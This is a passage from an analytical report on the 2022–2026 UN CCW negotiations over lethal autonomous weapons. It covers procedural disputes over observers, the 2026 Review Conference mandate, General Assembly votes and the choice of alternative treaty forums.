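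States then argued at length over how to describe what had happened. Russia wanted the final report to record that the High Contracting Parties had *decided* to switch to informal mode. Most speakers insisted that the chair had merely proposed a practical arrangement because there was no consensus. The compromise text, which Laura Varella of Reaching Critical Will reproduces in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024), records that the chair proposed informal mode without UN Web TV but with all other standard conference services, that nobody objected, and that the arrangement set no precedent. The wording mattered because a decision by the parties would have been easier for Russia to cite as accepted practice the following year.

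Observers also lost access in 2024 when the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, consulted them and High Contracting Parties separately between sessions. Human Rights Watch told the November meeting that it regretted the split, and Ireland and Mexico asked for a fully inclusive process. During the same week, the chair held a meeting on the rolling text for High Contracting Parties only. These arrangements had little to do with the rules of procedure, and neither Varella nor Stop Killer Robots attributed them to a Russian demand.

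The observers-only format was still in use in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations* (2026). An NGO in such a meeting does not hear which government wants a paragraph removed, or why. A campaigner deciding whom to lobby probably needs this information more than the chair's explanation.

### The half-hour meeting of 2025

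In September 2025 the coordinators of three regional groups told UNODA's support unit that they could not find anyone to chair the annual meeting. The Non-Aligned Movement eventually nominated Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, on the understanding that there would be no general debate and that the meeting would last one day instead of three; it lasted 31 minutes.

Seven academic and non-governmental organisations attended, including Stop Killer Robots and Article 36, but there was no debate for them to join. Participants could submit written papers instead. The United Nations listed 19 papers, including one from the ICRC and none from NGOs.

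States also gave up speaking time, so this was not a measure against observers, though it may have resulted from the earlier disputes. The official report gives no reason for the shortage of candidates. Varella (2025, in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*) was not surprised that delegations were reluctant to preside over the coming Review Conference after so many procedural fights, and the same reluctance would explain the trouble in finding a chair for 2025.

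### The Review Conference and the weeks before it

The Review Conference's Preparatory Committee met from 7 to 9 September 2026 and avoided a breakdown. Russia agreed to confirm the rules on the understanding that observers would keep to their area of expertise and not accuse anyone. The chair, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, took note of the remarks, asked whether the committee wished to confirm the rules and heard no objection. UN Web TV carried the meeting live in six languages. An unofficial, machine-generated transcript of the exchange is on the page for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

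Two months later the same issue stopped the annual conferences of the parties to two CCW protocols, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby-traps, held in Geneva on 12 and 13 November. Russia would not agree to the agenda, the rules or the organisation of work without new limits on observers. Other states refused, and both conferences ended without an agreed agenda. Efforts to find a compromise over the weekend had reportedly failed by Sunday evening.

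Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference at its opening session on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The objections pushed the discussions into an informal format that day, according to UNA-UK, an advocacy group cited in EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

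The conference did get to its subject, and by Tuesday Pakistan was telling delegates that the Convention's credibility depended on a single decision. A proposal to negotiate a protocol had clear majority support early in the week. By Friday afternoon states were drafting in a closed meeting, with the latest wording on a screen, and they continued until Saturday morning. Løvold's second article, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), follows the changes almost hour by hour, but its account of Russia's position relies on hallway talk and on what delegates "reportedly" said.

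Observers could watch the opening on UN Web TV. They evidently learned much about national positions after that, since Stop Killer Robots published a count of sympathetic states midweek. It's less clear how much of this they heard in the room and how much diplomats told them afterwards. They did not have open access to the final bargaining over the mandate.

Russia caused only part of that secrecy. Under the usual rules, NGOs would probably have missed the drafting on the final night anyway, although the ICRC could have attended.

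### Russia's case and its conditions

Russia says it does not oppose observers as such. Its delegate told the Preparatory Committee that their expertise could be useful, especially on technical questions. But the delegate complained that observers had used meetings in 2022 and 2023 to make "accusatory, politicized statements" against states parties when they should have been offering constructive suggestions. Russia considers the accusations far-fetched.

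Russia also has a legal argument. In 2024 it called Chapter 10 of the rules, which covers observers, very vague. In 2026 it argued that the chapter gives observers no automatic right to speak in plenary, and that their statements and papers should stay within their field of competence. It said the chair of the annual conference on mines had offered a constructive solution, and that EU countries in particular had received it badly.

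The rules do put such limits on NGOs, but they let the EU and the ICRC take part in the deliberations without those limits. Russia's reading therefore fits NGOs fairly well but fits the EU, the observer it objects to most, rather badly.

Russia's conditions became more detailed after 2023.

| Meeting | When observers could speak | What they could say | If an observer broke the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
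| Annual meeting, November 2024 | Once per organisation, informally, in a special segment after states had finished every substantive item | Only "nonpoliticized" statements | No penalty specified |
| Preparatory Committee, September 2026 | During plenary sessions, after states | Only their own specialism, with no politicisation and no accusations against states parties; the same for working papers | The confirmation of the rules would be void and the committee would have to reconsider it |
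| Protocol conferences, November 2026 | In a single segment at the end of the day | Only "in a non-politicised manner" | The whole observer segment would stop if any state party flagged a breach |

The 2024 conditions would also have let observers attend official plenary meetings and submit working documents. The September terms were the least restrictive about when observers could speak. Russia asked that states speak first on each agenda item, which Thöni said was already long-established practice. Russia called those terms a concession to the committee's technical nature and said they had no bearing on later meetings.

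The timing of an NGO's statement matters nearly as much as permission to make it. A group that speaks right after states on the same item can correct a claim or support a proposal while delegates are still considering it. Under the 2024 terms, NGOs would have spoken after states had finished discussing every subject. The United Kingdom objected in November 2026 that a slot at the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add".

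### The replies

Austria argued in 2024 that states could already deal with abuse, because any delegation can raise a point of order if an observer strays into politics. It said Russia was using a "very wide safety net" to address one specific problem, and that this did more harm than the problem itself. Austria also denied that Chapter 10 was unclear, saying the text plainly intends observers to take an active part, and recalled that the ICRC and NGOs had been instrumental in creating the CCW and its protocols. The room has usually heard the observer's accusation by the time a delegate raises a point of order, but it applies only to that observer and doesn't reduce anyone else's speaking time.

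Austria and Ireland added that the meeting's task was to confirm the rules, not reopen them. Germany and Peru doubted that an annual meeting had the authority to reinterpret the rules so heavily, which would come very close to amending them. Russia could plausibly answer that limiting an NGO to its area of competence only interprets a loose text, because the rules already contain that limit. But a quota of one statement per organisation, at the end of all business, goes well beyond the rules' wording.

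Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, raised a further objection to the November 2026 conditions, saying they amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members argued that letting one delegation end the segment would "upend the powers" of the conference president, according to Løvold, who quotes from the UN's transcripts.

This objection seems to deserve the most weight, because Russia's terms would have punished observers collectively. If the EU spoke first in the segment and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine, Russia could flag a breach and the segment would stop before the ICRC could deliver its statement on mine casualties. Russia also did not define "politicised". When Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States that September for weakening the GGE's report, it was accusing states parties, but the subject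 was clearly within its competence.

States divide differently over observers than over a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States, which resists binding rules, defended observers' participation in 2023 and 2024 and objected to Russia's conditions in 2026.

### The EU as target, NGOs and the ICRC as casualties

Løvold describes the EU as the real target of Russia's campaign, and Russia's statements support this view. On 13 November 2026, Russia's representative complained that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer" to politicise the discussion. The EU has taken part as an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine.

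None of Russia's recorded conditions applies to the EU alone. Its delegates speak of "non-governmental entities" under Chapter 10 and stretch the phrase to include regional organisations, so the limits would cover the EU, the ICRC and a four-person NGO alike. They would affect the EU much less, however. All 27 EU members are High Contracting Parties with their own seats, so any of them could read out the EU delegation's planned statement, and they remain in the room when observers have to leave. The ICRC and NGOs would need a friendly government to make their points for them.

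The conditions would not have spared Russia much criticism either, because rules on observers do not restrict what states can say. At the 2024 meeting, a group of 46 states expressed deep concern about reports that Russia was failing to comply with the CCW in Ukraine.

### What the chairs and UNODA could do

A chair can suggest compromises, call closed consultations and propose moving to informal mode, but cannot overrule an objection. In 2022, Damico wanted to keep the webcast but could not. Thöni had more success in September 2026 because he took note of Russia's understanding without endorsing or rejecting it, and no delegation pressed him to do either. This approach was harder to repeat in November, when Russia wanted assurances that a breach would end the observer segment. Giving them would have meant giving up some of the chair's authority over the meeting.

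UNODA had even less freedom to act. Its head, Izumi Nakamitsu, asked the Preparatory Committee in a video message to resolve outstanding procedural issues so that the Review Conference could concentrate on substance, but her office could not make states do so. Its staff could continue the ordinary services, as in 2024, and post the statements delegations sent in, but they could not keep a webcast going if a state objected.

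The official reports don't identify who caused a deadlock. In 2024 states recorded only that they had not reached consensus on the rules, and according to EconoTimes, the draft report of the 2026 Review Conference did not name any government as responsible. To find out who objected and why, readers have to consult the webcast of the opening hours or the accounts of groups such as Reaching Critical Will, which were in a dispute with Russia over their own right to speak.

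## The pace of the talks and the argument over where to hold them

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. They began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the GGE took over in November 2017. In 2019 the group endorsed eleven guiding principles, including two that few governments would have disputed: that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

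Supporters of a treaty hoped to get a negotiating mandate at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Instead, states told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In November 2023 they made the task more definite by asking for "a set of elements of an instrument". The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the 2023 mandate "a carefully crafted formula", and both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept it.

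### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript, though Human Rights Watch says the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th. The fullest description of the agreed elements is in a Japanese news article, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of a weapon and technology that can identify, select and attack targets without the operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. A missile that steers itself towards a tank its operator has picked would presumably be excluded.

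Under the report's recommendations, states would keep the weapons under responsible human command and control. They would limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. The recommendations also include measures against biased data and "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text in the last week. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version refers only to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, where earlier drafts had referred to international law in general. This change affects the rest of the text and leaves out human rights law, which also applies to policing and border control.

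### The Secretary-General's deadline

On 5 October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to negotiate a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, and to finish by 2026. News reports have described this request slightly inaccurately. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a call for a ban by 2026, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as a deadline for launching negotiations rather than finishing them.

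They renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, six days before the GGE's last session, and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". By then states could no longer meet the original deadline, because they had not yet agreed to start negotiating.

The appeal puts UNODA in a slightly awkward position. It works for Guterres, but it also services meetings for Russia and the United States, which oppose the treaty he wants. The UN Charter forbids Secretariat staff to take instructions from any government, but does not require the Secretary-General to stay silent on policy. Speaking about the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, UNODA's head, Izumi Nakamitsu, described the Secretariat's job as assisting negotiations so that all states feel they are taking part, according to a machine-written summary by Citizen Portal. The same duty applies in the CCW.

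Guterres used the conclusions of his 2024 report on states' views, which UNODA officials introduced in New York, to repeat his own call for a treaty by 2026. An opponent of a treaty could fairly object to that. But the appeal doesn't seem to have made UNODA's work in Geneva harder, since Russia's procedural objections there were about observers rather than the Secretariat. It gave campaigners a date to quote, and governments faced few consequences for missing it.

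### Rival plans for the Review Conference

The GGE's mandate ended in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a slower version that called for a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, expected fierce opposition from the United States and Russia. On 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding instrument.

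| Plan | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft by 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

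### From "protocol" to "instrument"

Schialer's plan had the backing of a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year version. Opponents then took it apart a few words at a time. Løvold records the main steps:

- On Thursday evening, 19 November, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all the operative parts. Delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
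- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate". Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During Friday night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". The presumption disappeared soon afterwards.
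- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2 a.m. text. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 a.m.

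Other states besides Russia and the United States also resisted binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats named the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, which resembles one of Friday night's drafts. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

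The treaty's supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Without a new mandate, the CCW would have had no further talks on autonomous weapons. Russia could accept that outcome more easily than Brazil or Austria could, so it had more leverage in the negotiations at three in the morning.

### What the final document commits states to

States adopted the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, with oral amendments. 日本時事新聞 compared the adopted version on UNODA's website with the earlier proposals and confirmed that states did not agree to "negotiate". The GGE is to elaborate by consensus an instrument that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can implement those laws, without prejudging the instrument's nature. It will also consider whether those laws need codifying or developing.

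The decision requires the GGE's report to recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Politico's statement that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument is accurate for the main task but slightly misleading about the decision as a whole. A protocol is still possible, but states must agree by consensus to recommend one.

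The GGE will meet in Geneva on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the annual meeting, which runs from 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group will report to the 2028 meeting. States put the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700 and agreed to add one full-time post to UNODA's Implementation Support Unit.

The mandate leaves most of the substance open, including whether there will be any new prohibitions. The ICRC has proposed bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, but neither has been adopted. The conference also never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review how the CCW and its protocols were working.

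### Half full or half empty

Nakamitsu, who has to service the next two years of talks, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, given that Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year. She also urged states to start work at once, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but described the overwhelming support for negotiations during the week as a strong signal. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, was harsher, saying that delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. In October the coalition had said that states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or did not specify an outcome, calling such a mandate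 "a meaningless waste of resources", but states accepted one a month later.

Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought". This seems right about Russia's objection to the word "negotiate", but it overstates the American success. The United States had asked for a non-binding instrument and a five-year mandate, but it got a two-year mandate that left the instrument's legal status open. The task has also become a little firmer, moving from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and to an instrument in 2026. At that rate, though, states could take several more years to reach a text, and any of them could still block it.

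### The votes in New York

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and the full General Assembly usually follows in December.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 | Two days of consultations in New York |
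| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 | Completion of the GGE's elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Vote still to come on 21 November | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

Support for the resolutions has hardly changed in four years, even though their demands have grown, so the steady total is more encouraging for treaty supporters than it looks. The opposition has changed more. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against those of 2025 and 2026. The only other countries to vote against in October 2026 were Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, while China abstained.

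None of these votes moved the talks to New York. In 2026 the First Committee asked the CCW to negotiate, and a government could support that partly to keep the subject in Geneva. So 163 states would not necessarily vote for negotiations under the General Assembly.

### The case for voluntary rules

The United States argued in its November working paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on autonomous weapons. It said autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. It also said a non-binding instrument would be easier to update as technology and military practice change, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification.

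The point about ratification is sound, since treaties often take years to enter into force. But the American plan allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version, at least a year longer than Schialer allowed for a draft protocol. Governments can agree on voluntary rules quickly when they want to. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, and by that November dozens of governments had endorsed it, though Russia and China had not. The United States can evidently unite friendly governments behind voluntary standards, but that does little to restrain its rivals.

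Japan has made a more cautious version of the argument. In its 2024 submission to the UN, it asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones and said that states with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 explains the concern that if China, Russia and North Korea stay outside a protocol, Japan would accept limits that its neighbours do not. This is a serious reason to want the major powers to take part, but a weaker reason to prefer guidelines, because those neighbours could ignore guidelines just as easily.

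### Staying in the CCW

Many supporters of a treaty also want to remain in Geneva. The 42 countries that backed Brazil's statement in September 2025 said they were ready for negotiations "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the Convention. Their military experts attend the GGE, and rules they had helped write would probably affect more weapons than rules written without them. (North Korea is not a party, so the CCW doesn't solve all of Japan's problem.)

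The best precedent is the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which had 111 parties in May 2026. But the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Blinding lasers were also a narrow category that the major powers could give up with little military loss, while several of them now see autonomy as central to their future forces.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could let others negotiate one and stay out. But the consensus rule also allows it to block a protocol for everyone. Campaigners have suggested that a majority of states call a conference under Article 8, which would prevent a single state from blocking the start of negotiations. That state might still be able to block the result, because Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the Convention, which they adopted by consensus.

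### Negotiating under the General Assembly

The Assembly can set up a negotiating conference by majority vote. All 193 UN members could attend, including the 65 or so outside the CCW, and the majority could admit observers on the terms used for the 2025 consultations.

Two earlier treaties suggest what might happen if the talks moved to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia and India have never joined, but China did in 2020. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a conference the Assembly had convened, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

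The Arms Trade Treaty is the more encouraging case for autonomous weapons because consensus failed only at the end, after most major exporters had helped shape the text. The vote saved work that was nearly finished. States could try a similar vote if the GGE comes close to a protocol by 2028 and one or two governments block it. If they moved the talks to New York in 2027 with only the September elements, they would be doing so much earlier in the process, probably against American and Russian opposition.

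### A separate treaty, as with landmines and cluster munitions

Løvold concluded after the Review Conference that states serious about protecting people would have to look outside the CCW. The two processes usually cited as models for this both followed disappointments in the CCW. In May 1996 states strengthened the CCW's protocol on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of 1997, and 122 did. Ten years later the CCW's Third Review Conference failed to agree on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway started its own process, and states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008.

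In both processes, participants joined by choice, and the rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. NGOs also gained a more secure place. Article 11 of the cluster munitions treaty, as the United Nations quotes it, lists relevant NGOs among those that may be invited to the parties' meetings. One government can't reopen the question of whether NGOs may attend at the start of a session, as Russia has done in the CCW.

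The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty. Even so, the treaties seem to have influenced some outsiders. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016 after falling orders and years of pressure from investors. But that influence did not hold during the war in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and in 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine its own stocks.

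The landmine treaty has since lost members too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia, and Ukraine has declared that it is suspending its obligations. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, but the states that left all face an armed neighbour that had never accepted the ban, which is the situation Japan fears.

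This is a stronger argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons than it was against the 1997 landmine ban. Many armies then regarded anti-personnel mines as useful but dispensable, and few governments near Russia or China are likely to see autonomous drones that way. Inspectors can also count mines in a warehouse far more easily than they can check what a drone's software permits. A separate treaty would probably contain the clearest prohibitions but attract the states least likely to break them. It would be most likely to influence other states if it focused on weapons that target people, where the stigma is strongest and, according to the ICRC, military use is still limited.

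States can pursue talks in more than one forum. Canada's process took fourteen months from invitation to signature, so a government that issued a similar invitation in early 2027 could have a treaty open for signature before the GGE reports in late 2028. Supporters of the new process would have to staff both sets of talks, as would the NGOs that follow them at their own expense.
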